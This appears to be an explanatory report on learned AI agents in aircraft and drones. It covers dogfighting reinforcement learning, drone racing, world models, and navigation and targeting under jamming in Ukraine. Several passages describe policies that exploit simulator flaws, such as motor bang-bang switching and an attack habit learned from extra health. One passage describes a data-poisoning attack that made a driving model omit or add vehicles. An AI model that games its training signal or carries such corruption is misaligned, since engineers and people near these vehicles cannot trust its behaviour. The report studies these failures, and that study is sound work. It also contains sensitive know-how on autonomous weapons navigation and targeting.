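A computer can work out ACAS X's best advisory for every situation in advance because five variables are enough to describe each one. Describing a dogfight, a close-range fight between two jets, takes dozens. Splitting each of 30 variables into ten steps would give a table with 10³⁰ entries, far too many to fill in. Engineers therefore have a neural network learn a policy by fighting in a simulator, though its skill may not carry over to real aircraft, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap.

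### How one agent learned to dogfight

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose eight teams to build software pilots, or agents, for simulated F-16s. Lockheed Martin's agent came second in this contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how they trained it by reinforcement learning, which has three ingredients:

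- observations, here the position, speed and orientation of both jets, which the simulator supplied without any sensor noise;
- actions, here settings for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, which the agent chose 50 times a second;
- a reward, the score that training tries to raise.

The simulator's own score counted only damage. A jet did damage while it held the other in a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet:

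damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate is 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An untrained agent moves the controls at random and rarely points its jet at the opponent, so it gets almost no score to learn from. With advice from fighter pilots, the team added smaller rewards for closing in behind the opponent, and penalties for overshooting or flying too near the 1,000-foot floor.

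The agent's network estimates Q(s, a), the same quantity that fills the ACAS X table, but with expected rewards in place of costs. After a simulated step, training compares the estimate with

r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount of 0.99 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference, and adjusts the policy to favour actions with a high Q. Unlike ACAS X, Lockheed's agent never had the probabilities of the possible next states, and learned from the states the simulator produced. The method also adds a small bonus for varied actions, so that the agent keeps trying new ones.

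A single training run took tens of thousands of fights. The first opponents followed simple scripts. Once the agent won more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent. The finished agent had three flying policies, one for getting behind the opponent and two for shooting, and a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. Training a flying policy took up to a month.

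Such a policy depends closely on its simulator. While training the shooting policies, Pope and colleagues gave both jets ten times their normal health so that fights would last longer and give more practice. In the final, the agent tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, but it usually did not survive long enough to make that pass. The team suspects that the agent learned this habit from training with the extra health.

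The other mishap came from running the same network on a different type of graphics processor, which changed its outputs by about a millionth for the same inputs. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew and turned some wins into losses. Rounding the numbers fixed this, but a real jet differs from its simulation by much more than a millionth.

### Five wins with perfect information

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account of the final, held in August 2020. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Most of these fights ended quickly, with the agent firing very accurately as the jets first met. Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of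 the same course.

The agents always knew exactly where their opponent was, and DeMay and colleagues list this "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. Banger had to follow the other jet through a virtual-reality headset, although the display included aids meant to give him the same information.

He was also used to different rules. Air Force pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other and may fire the gun only from certain angles. The agent had no such limits, though its jet could not turn harder than a real F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The agent could also make adjustments much faster than a person can react, though not on the "nanosecond level" the magazine reports, because the simulator accepted a new command only every 20 milliseconds.

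Banger lasted longer in each round as he tried to learn the agent's methods, so a longer match might have been closer. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, worried that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator (The Next Web, 2020), a possibility that only a flight could rule out.

### Learned agents in a real F-16

In December 2022 four teams loaded AI agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The agents flew the real jet against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take over. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without quantifying them.

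In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. The agent defended at first, and later both jets attacked nose to nose. The software moved the controls and chose the manoeuvres. People chose the scenarios, and two pilots on board monitored the jet and switched between agents. Defense News (2024) reported that the pilots never had to take over. Officials declined to say how often the agent won. They said they wanted to show that they could test such agents safely.

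The campaign is decent evidence for that narrower claim but weak evidence that any particular agent is reliable. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), so any two flights may have tested different agents. Even if the agent had stayed the same, 21 flights without a rescue would be a small sample, because an agent that needed rescuing on one flight in eight would still have a 6 per cent chance of getting through all of them.

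The teams could change the software so quickly because they did not have to trust it to be safe. The X-62A has a safety system that can disconnect the agent, which is a form of runtime assurance. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says this system lets the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

### Correcting the simulator and varying it

Drone racing offers better public data than air combat on the gap between simulation and real flight. Pilots steer small drones through a course of gates by video, crashes cost little, and the races are timed, so the results are not disputed.

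Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat champion pilots. It won 15 of 25 races against three of them in 2022, and its makers published the work in 2023. The team trained its policy in a simulator, then corrected the simulator with data from real flights. Motion-capture cameras around the hall recorded the drone's actual position. The difference between the drone's recorded motion and the simulator's prediction is called the residual error. For example, if the simulator predicts that full power at a certain speed gives an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, and the drone reaches only 27, the residual is −3. The engineers fitted a model to many such residuals, added its output to the simulator's and trained the policy further.

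Swift's team did this for both the drone's motion and the errors in its estimate of its own position. The second correction matters because a policy trained only on exact positions may react badly when the estimate drifts.

The weakness of this approach is that it needs tracking cameras. *On Your Own* (2025), from a later racing project, reports that its drone outperformed professional pilots in a hall with a tracking system and was "competitive" with a champion in a hall without one. The human opponents differed, so the two results do not show exactly how much the cameras help.

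Another remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's settings. For each flight, the simulator draws drag, motor strength, delay and other settings at random from ranges around their measured values. A policy that does well across these ranges cannot depend on any one value being right, and the real drone's values will, with luck, fall within them.

A team from Delft University of Technology used this method at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers supplied the drones and banned outside tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The team varied most settings by 40 to 50 per cent in training. Their drone reached 100 kilometres an hour and knocked out three human champions. It completed the two-lap course in 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, while the fastest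 human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds. Neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final.

The method doesn't guarantee such speeds. Another entrant, which used a more conventional chain of planning and control, reached 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

Bahnam and colleagues also found a way to use real flight data without a tracking system. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after every crash, so the team would fly the course with a cautious policy and record images. A computer then searched for the camera angle at which the gates predicted from the drone's estimated position best overlapped with the gates in those images. This works because a gate's exact size and shape are known.

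Varying the simulated conditions more widely in training tends to make a policy fly cautiously, because it must cope with both weak and strong motors. The team's fastest policy trained with narrower ranges for several settings. The most reliable policy took about seven seconds longer to fly the course and completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights. The team attributes most of the failures to hardware or to work still in progress.

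The simulator's lap times closely matched the real ones, but it predicted crashes poorly. It left out errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, which caused some of the real crashes. Anyone deciding whether an aircraft may fly by itself will care more about crashes than lap times, and a simulator good enough to train a winning drone can still be a poor guide to how often that drone fails.

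Drone racing also does not involve an opponent who fights back. In a separate race with four drones in the air at once, the Delft drone flew more than twice as fast as the slowest but came third because it had no way to avoid the others.

### Why fights beyond visual range are harder

Modern fighter pilots mostly expect to fire missiles at each other from tens of kilometres away, before either can see the other's aircraft. A policy for such a fight has incomplete information, so it must act on an estimate of where the enemy is, based on radar returns, warnings and reports from other aircraft, some of them old. A missile covering 60 kilometres at an average of 1,000 metres a second takes a minute to arrive, and by then a jet flying at 300 metres a second could be anywhere within 18 kilometres of where it was at launch.

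The enemy also tries to make that belief wrong. A pilot can switch off the radar, release decoys or turn side-on, which makes the jet harder for many radars to pick out from the ground behind it. The drone faced no such deception when it used its elevation map. An agent that trains against copies of itself can learn to expect these tricks, but only those the simulator allows. The simulator must also contain the enemy's radars and missiles, whose performance is secret. Engineers can vary a missile's assumed range, as the Delft team varied its motors, but they can't do this for a device they don't know exists.

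Long delays make learning harder too. Lockheed used a discount of 0.99 per step at 50 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. This is tolerable in a gunfight that ends in seconds, but a missile fired now may hit a minute later. Engineers can bring the discount closer to 1, but the learning algorithm must then identify which of several thousand earlier actions led to the hit.

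Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E, a fighter built by the Swedish company Saab, on three test flights. The two companies report that it manoeuvred by itself in fights beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire, and that its opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D. The pilot decided whether to shoot and could take back control. Sweden's defence procurement agency commissioned the work, but the claims about how well the agent flew come from its makers. An opponent in a planned test is also unlikely to try as hard to deceive the agent as an enemy would.

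### Uncrewed jets beside crewed fighters

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. It is testing two, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Other companies, including Shield AI, supply some of the software that flies them. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, describes its Hivemind software as taking the role of a human pilot or operator.

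Such a description does not specify how much of the software is learned, since "AI" can also mean rules that engineers wrote by hand. The flights so far are therefore better evidence of how people and software divide the work than of whether simulator training works in real flight.

In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours while its software carried out commands from an operator on the ground, Military Times (2026) reported. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind first flew the YFQ-44A the same month. In April the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit took the YFQ-44A into an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the people who would use such jets in war, not just test engineers, worked on tactics and procedures, according to the U.S. Air Force.

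Over the summer both types flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighters did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). An F-22 pilot first directed one of them in early October, giving a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force calls "high-level tactical directives". The jet's software worked out how to carry them out, then flew the manoeuvres and performed some simulated combat tasks. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to direct an older drone, the MQ-20 (Defense One, 2025, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*). The Air Force plans to make the F-22 the first fighter to direct the new jets (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

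In this arrangement, the pilot sets the goals and the software flies the jet. The broader the pilot's orders, the more decisions are left to the software. If the order is to clear an area of enemy aircraft, the software may have to pick the targets itself, and the jet could then count as an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive.

The most ambitious claim comes from Shield AI, which says its Hivemind software flew several of the jets in formation on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the software also carried out tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Keeping formation is close to the problem that collision-avoidance software already solves, because friendly aircraft can share their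 positions. The tactics are harder, but how impressive they were depends on what the opponent could hide and whether it could respond, so a successful demonstration alone doesn't establish that they would work against a capable enemy.

A flight "beyond visual range" does not necessarily involve combat. In December 2025 Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as practice targets, in what the Navy called its first fully autonomous flight of a mission beyond visual range. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, explains that the phrase meant the remote operator could not see the aircraft.

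The YFQ-42A has also launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2 December 2026). Such a launch tests whether the missile drops clear of the aircraft and flies. It is not evidence that software can choose targets, because the missile leaves the bay the same way whether a person or software gives the order.

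### DARPA's next step

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. DARPA plans to fly the agents first on crewed F-16s and later on an uncrewed jet. Its longer-term idea is for software to handle tactical tasks such as dogfighting while the pilot supervises several aircraft as a "battle manager". Javorsek set this out in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

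The programme also needs better simulators, with models of aircraft, sensors and weapons that run fast enough for training, estimate their own uncertainty and improve as flight data comes in. Parts of these simulators would be learned, so errors in an agent's training could come from a neural network as well as from an engineer's equations.

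## Learned world models and the errors they introduce

A learned world model is trained on recorded data and may capture effects that nobody thought to include in a hand-written simulator. Its mistakes are also hard to find, partly because it has no separate number for a quantity such as drag, which an engineer could correct in a hand-written simulator. Small drones using learned models have flown well in places that resemble the training data. They can perform much worse elsewhere, and smooth flight or realistic images from the model may not reveal the problem.

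### Predicting the picture or a summary of it

Tran divides these models into two families by what they learn to predict. Generative models predict what a camera would show next. The network receives the latest images and an action, such as "turn left", and produces the next image. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this error:

error = distance between the predicted image and the recorded image

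The predicted image then becomes the input for the next prediction, so a person or a software agent can move through a scene that the model generates. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the best-known example. Ordinary video has no record of actions, so Genie 3 infers them from changes between frames. NVIDIA, the chip maker, trains its Cosmos models to predict video too, but one version also outputs motor commands for robots.

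Models in the other family, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, produce no image at all. An encoder network turns video into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. Training hides parts of each video, and a second network has to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the rest:

error = distance between the predicted representation and the actual one

An encoder that gave every video the same representation would make this error zero but be useless. To prevent this, the designers compute the actual representation with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which is not trained directly to reduce the error.

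According to the survey *World Models* (2026), non-generative world models learn which parts of the future are predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail. A drone in a forest, for example, does not need the position of every leaf. Tran reports early benchmarks in which such models needed 1.5 to 6 times less training data than generative ones, though it is unclear whether that advantage holds at larger scale.

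Either kind of training can leave out what matters most in flight. A power line covers few pixels, so omitting it only slightly increases a generative model's error. A representation may omit it too, because a power line rarely affects what happens next in a video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) acknowledges more generally that what its robot planner can do depends on the information the representation has captured.

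### Choosing between imagined futures

Software can plan by using a learned model to predict the outcomes of different actions and then comparing them. It can score whole sequences of actions and carry out only the first step of the best one.

To control a robot arm, V-JEPA 2's planner takes a picture of the next subgoal and searches for the actions whose predicted representation is closest to the picture's. After training on more than a million hours of internet video, the model needed only 62 hours of robot video to handle objects in new places, though people still had to supply the subgoals.

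*PAWN* (2026) applies the same comparison to drones that follow directions in ordinary language, and says that this field has not used it systematically. One obstacle is computing time. *Skytopia* (2026) points out that a drone cannot pause while a full world model runs. If the model takes 0.3 seconds to compute, a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 3 metres on an old command. *Skytopia* therefore uses prediction only during training.

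DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, had already moved the imagining into training. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, used it to teach a policy to race drones from images. The world model has five parts:

- an encoder, which compresses each camera image into a short code;
- a memory, which the network updates from the previous memory, code and action;
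- a dynamics predictor, which estimates the next code from the memory alone, without the new image;
- predictors for the reward and for whether the flight continues or ends, for example in a crash;
- a decoder, which turns the code back into an image, so that training penalises a code that has lost information.

The drone first flies in an ordinary simulator, and the world model learns from the recordings. The policy then practises inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it chooses an action, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code in place of a camera image. This continues for 16 steps. In simplified form, the score of an imagined flight is

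score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₆ + γ¹⁶V

Here each r is a predicted reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and V is a learned estimate of the total reward after the last step. Training makes actions more likely if they led to better scores than expected. During a real flight, the software does not compare possible futures, because the policy already reflects the comparisons made in training.

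Policies trained inside a world model need far fewer simulator steps. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, trained policies to steer a drone around obstacles. A standard method with no world model needed 1.9 to 7.5 million simulator steps to match what DreamerV3 achieved with one million. In Romero and colleagues' racing tests, two standard methods learned almost nothing from images in 20 million steps. DreamerV3 learned to race, but training took about 240 hours.

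### Drones that have flown with learned models

In Romero and colleagues' real-world flights, the drone reached 9 metres a second using simulated camera images. A computer rendered these images from the drone's position and sent commands back by radio. The flights therefore tested whether the policy could handle the drone's real motion, but not whether it could handle real images.

The Delft group that won the race in Abu Dhabi has since run a DreamerV3 policy on the same type of drone, with a real camera and all computing on board (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025, *SkyDreamer*). One network marks which pixels belong to a gate, and the policy turns those marks and some motion readings into motor commands. The drone reached 21 metres a second and accelerations of 6 g.

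*AirDreamer* (2026) reports slower flights among obstacles, at about 1 metre a second. The drone reached its goal in all five real layouts. In one, it started inside a C-shaped obstacle, which it had not met in training, and escaped by first flying three metres away from its goal. But in 150 simulated flights through cluttered maps, it reached the goal only 59.3 per cent of the time, against 54.0 per cent for the best competing method. That gap is weak evidence that the world model helped, because success rates varied by about 15 percentage points.

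Zanatta and colleagues investigated most thoroughly when such a model fails. They trained four versions in a simulated room with five obstacles, varying only how the obstacles moved between flights. They then tested each version in simulation with ten obstacles and flew it three times in a real L-shaped corridor containing industrial objects.

| Obstacle layouts in training | Success in the same kind of layout | Success with ten obstacles | Real L-shaped corridor |
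|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 54.5% | 0 of 3 |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 |
| Varied, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Fully random | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 |

Of the four versions, the one that scored best under familiar conditions did worst under unfamiliar ones. A buyer who tested them only in layouts like those used in training would have chosen the one that later crashed. A real flight might not have exposed the problem either, because all four versions succeeded every time in a real corridor that resembled the simulation.

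The survey *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other learned models that researchers have put on real drones. Companies also use generated worlds for training and testing. The self-driving software company Wayve generates rare road situations such as sudden cut-ins, and Google DeepMind has tested a game-playing agent in worlds that Genie 3 produced.

Most of the military uses that Tran describes are proposals. A world model could help a drone steer by its own sensors when an enemy jams satellite navigation, a modest step from the flights above. Tran also suggests that a general model could let weaker states simulate advanced weapons with far less physical testing, though they would still need some. This is much more speculative because ordinary video contains little information about airflow at five times the speed of sound, and anyone checking the model's predictions would need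 the same secret test data that the model was supposed to replace.

### How a small error grows

When a model's prediction becomes its next input, an error in one step carries over into the next. If the error grows by a fraction g at each step, then after n steps

error = first error × (1 + g)ⁿ

An error that grows by 5 per cent a step is 4.3 times its original size after 30 steps and almost 19 times after 60. Romero and colleagues stop each imagined flight after 16 steps to balance computation against the ability to capture longer-term effects. Verraest and colleagues also use 16 steps, which in their case cover only 0.18 seconds. A short horizon limits compounding but makes the policy depend more on the accuracy of the learned estimate V, which has to account for everything after the last step.

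Zanatta and colleagues measured how the model's errors grow on a real drone by cutting off the sensor readings that the drone's policy used. The policy alternated between 2.5 seconds of real readings and 5 seconds of the model's predictions as the drone flew along a corridor with five obstacles. The drone covered 24.7 metres in 27.9 seconds without a collision, and flew on predictions alone for 66 per cent of that time. A conventional autopilot handled the low-level control.

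With the sensors off, the average squared prediction error rose from 0.030 in the first half-second to 0.048 after five seconds, then fell when the sensors came back. The 60 per cent increase took about 50 steps, or roughly 1 per cent a step. At 5 per cent a step, the error would have grown more than elevenfold. The slow growth is encouraging for a drone that briefly loses its camera. But only the drone was moving in the corridor, and elsewhere another aircraft could turn while the sensors were off. The error is also averaged over the whole image, so it can be low even when the edge of one obstacle is in the wrong place.

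A learned model's estimates can also drift during long flights. Verraest and colleagues trained their model on sequences of at most 256 steps, then ran it in simulated flights of 2,000 steps. Some of the model's estimates of the drone's properties, such as how strongly each propeller responded, gradually became less accurate.

Training can also exploit a model's errors, because it favours any behaviour that scores well, even if it does so only because the model leaves something out. Verraest and colleagues found that their policies often switched the motors rapidly between full power and off. This can be the fastest way to fly in simulation, but it overheats real motors and can burn them out, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes. Engineers can easily notice an overheating motor, but they might not discover a subtler omission until there is a crash.

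### Realistic videos with the wrong physics

Generative models produce output that people can inspect, which should make their mistakes easier to catch. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, examined videos from six models, mostly of driving scenes. In one, a blue car suddenly appears from behind a truck. In another, a car changes direction abruptly and traffic lights float in the air. Automatic judges rated the videos from 1 to 4 on physics, traffic rules, consistency and other criteria, and the models averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. Baraldi and colleagues consider human ratings more reliable. The scores also do not measure how often such faults would make a vehicle act dangerously.

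Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and compared the footage with predictions from eight models. Each model saw the start of an event, either as a single frame or as up to three seconds of video, and generated the next five seconds. The test, called Physics-IQ, measures where, when and how much things move, and how closely the images match. A score of 100 means a prediction matches the film as well as a second filming of the same event does.

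The best model scored 29.5 on the physics test. Asked to continue a video of a burning match being lowered into water, one model added a candle, which the match then lit. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos. Another AI model could tell them from real ones only 55.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0, partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the test penalises heavily.

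Tran describes realism and physical understanding in this study as "essentially uncorrelated", a stronger claim than the data support. The correlation was moderate, at −0.46, but with only eight models, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time. The study therefore cannot distinguish a moderate relationship from none. It does show that a model can make convincing videos and still predict physical events badly.

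The problem persists in newer models. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected misleading descriptions in the test and removed irrelevant movements from its recordings. On this corrected version, six newer models, including Sora 2 and a version of Cosmos 3, scored between 25 and 35 out of 100. The scoring formula also changed, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the earlier 29.5. Better-written prompts alone raised Sora 2's score from about 16 to 27, which suggests that some low scores reflect the wording of the prompts.

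Rädsch and colleagues also found that Sora 2 had become much worse. With the original prompts, it scored about 41 in a single run in October 2025 and about 16 in April 2026. They do not explain the drop. An army that rents a model from a supplier could face the same problem if the model changes after the army tests it.

Better images can still help agents. Tran cites research in which agents performed better when their world model had higher visual quality, perhaps because small details carry information that an agent needs. But the physics must be checked even when the images are good. *RoboGaze* (2026), which describes an automatic search for faults in generated robot videos, warns that finding no visible fault does not mean a robot could carry out the action.

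### Corrupted data and unreadable representations

An enemy could introduce errors on purpose. Tran describes an experiment, published in February 2026, in which researchers altered the input data of a generative driving model so that its videos left out vehicles or added extra ones. Evaluators judged up to 55 per cent of the targeted attempts successful. Driving software trained on the altered videos was about 20 per cent worse at planning and about 4 per cent worse at detecting objects.

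The videos still looked normal, so a person checking them might not have noticed anything wrong. The Pentagon's testing manual does not cover whether a training environment is trustworthy. The experiment concerned cars, so the losses for an aircraft could be larger or smaller. An average loss may also understate the danger, because a capable attacker would want the software to fail in one particular situation and do well in all others, which would hardly change the average score.

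Models like V-JEPA 2 do not produce video that engineers could check. If one fails, engineers have only a list of numbers and the result of the robot's action to examine. Tran calls this opacity inherent to the method, because training discards information as irrelevant without any record of what was lost.

Verraest and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a decoder that turns the model's internal state into the drone's position, speed and properties, such as the top speed of its motors, instead of an image. The simulator supplies the true values during training. In flight, engineers can compare the decoded position with the real one, and afterwards they can replay the recorded readings through an improved model without flying again. This helped with a fault in which the software sometimes failed to register that the drone had passed a gate because the estimated position was slightly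 off. The team responded by moving the threshold by 15 centimetres.

A decoder of this kind works only for quantities that its designers thought to include and that are labelled in the training data. It can recover position and speed, but usually not whether a man is surrendering. The policy also acts on the whole internal state, so decoding the position correctly does not explain a decision to turn left.

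### Replanning, physics and measures of doubt

The usual way to limit compounding errors is to replan often from fresh sensor readings, so that the machine need not rely on a long prediction. If an error grows by 5 per cent a step and the machine replans every five steps, the error becomes only 1.28 times larger before the next correction. The model must be small enough to run on board, which is the aim of *FlowPilot* (2026), a drone system that learns to predict future depth images and a flight path together. Successive plans must also be consistent, because a drone that keeps switching between passing a tree on the left and on the right may hit it.

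Replanning corrects the estimate of the drone's position but not the model itself. If the model leaves out power lines, every new plan may route the drone through them. Fresh readings also come too late if the drone is already too close to a hillside to avoid it.

Engineers can reduce what a network has to learn by giving it the physics they already know. *DiffDreamer* (2026) describes a drone controller that uses a physics simulator for the drone's own motion and a learned model for the motion of outside objects, such as a moving gate. In training it outperformed methods that relied on only one of the two. The real flights were a proof of concept that used carefully measured drone parameters and tracking cameras to supply the drone's position. This division suits aircraft because engineers understand flight much better than they can predict what other people will do, but it leaves the enemy's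 behaviour, the hardest part of combat, to the learned model.

A system can estimate how reliable its predictions are. One common method is to train several networks separately and compare their predictions. If five networks all place a wall between 9 and 10 metres away, a drone can continue. If their predictions range from 3 to 15 metres, it can slow down, or a runtime monitor can hand control to a simpler program.

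Comparing the predictions of several networks to detect errors works best when the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on the same fixed layout may agree in an unfamiliar corridor and still be wrong. An enemy who builds a decoy is trying to create a scene in which every network confidently makes the same wrong prediction.

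## Navigating and finding targets when signals are jammed

Drones in Ukraine have to use their environment models in combat, against an enemy who jams both satellite navigation and the radio link to the operator. A drone that loses satellite navigation needs another way to find its position. If it also loses the radio link, its software has to make any remaining decisions, which may include what to hit.

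### Finding a position without satellites

The oldest method is dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the speed, direction and time travelled since. The inertial navigation used by the drone at the ridge is one form, and other forms drift too. If a drone measures only its speed through the air, an undetected side wind of 5 metres a second will push it 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes.

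A camera can detect that wind. In visual odometry, software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as stones or the corner of a field, and measures how fast they move across the image. For a camera pointing straight down in level flight over flat ground,

ground speed = height × angular speed of the points below

If a drone at a height of 100 metres sees points on the ground pass at 0.2 radians a second, its ground speed is 20 metres a second. If it overestimates its height by 5 per cent, it overestimates its speed by the same percentage, and after 10 kilometres its estimated position will be 500 metres too far ahead. The method also needs visible features to track, which calm water, fresh snow and darkness do not provide. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the American drone maker Skydio could at first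 use the method only below 30 metres, because the ground offered too few features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

Matching the ground to a stored map avoids this drift, because each match gives a position directly. TERCOM matches terrain heights, and other systems compare the camera's view with satellite pictures. An industry representative told CSIS that some of Ukraine's long-range drones use such pictures to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide.

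Map matching can fail suddenly. One field may look like another, and snow, ploughing or shelling can change the ground after the satellite has photographed it. Engineers therefore combine map matching with odometry, which carries the state estimate from one match to the next. The software gives less weight to a match that lies far from the predicted position. This works only if the software has a realistic estimate of how far the odometry may have drifted. If that estimate is much too low, the software will reject the correct match.

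### Ingenuity's last flight

Mars has no navigation satellites, so NASA's Ingenuity helicopter relied on visual odometry. Its designers planned for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground, but it made 72. By the last, on 18 January 2024, it had reached steep, almost featureless sand ripples.

NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, on what was meant to be a short flight, climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough ground features to track. The helicopter needed a good estimate of its speed to avoid sliding sideways as it landed, and photographs indicate that it touched down with a high horizontal speed. It most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple and tilted so abruptly that all four rotor blades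 snapped.

Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, called this the most likely of several scenarios that fit the data. He added that steep slopes may have contributed, according to SpaceNews.

In EASA's terms, the helicopter had left its operational domain. Its many successful flights over pebbles were a poor guide to how it would perform over smooth sand. Detecting the problem in flight might not have saved it, because it would still have had to land without a reliable speed estimate.

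### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

The most common aid is software that controls the drone during the last stretch of an attack. The operator finds and marks a target in the video, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it. CSIS found that Russian jammers around valuable equipment typically cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone flying at 20 metres a second must fly without its operator's control for 10 to 15 seconds. Ukraine began buying AI-assisted drones in 2024 with an order for 10,000, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on small first-person-view drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

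Russia's cheap Molniya drone has a similar aid. It follows a moving patch that stands out from the background, without identifying the object, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025.

Other software looks for targets itself and marks them on the operator's screen. By early 2025 its recognition range had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that its software recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. CSIS adds that such software can identify decoys and camouflage that fool people, but only if engineers keep retraining it as the enemy changes its disguises.

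Navigation aids can leave people with different tasks. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route by itself, and an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand, the reverse of the arrangement on small drones. In a 2024 demonstration, Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone withstood seven jammers at a test range. Its software then helped it navigate 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery that Ukrainian forces destroyed with rockets.

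### How much the aids improve the hit rate

CSIS's report on Ukraine gives the most widely quoted figures. Breaking Defense (2025) reported them in March 2025 as a "three- or four-fold" improvement.

| Drone | Missions that succeed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, most missions | 10–15% | Ukrainian front-line operators |
| Small drone, highly skilled operator | 30–50% | Ukrainian front-line operators |
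| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees |

These are estimates from interviews, some with people who sell the equipment, and nobody appears to have tested them in a controlled trial. "Success" means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

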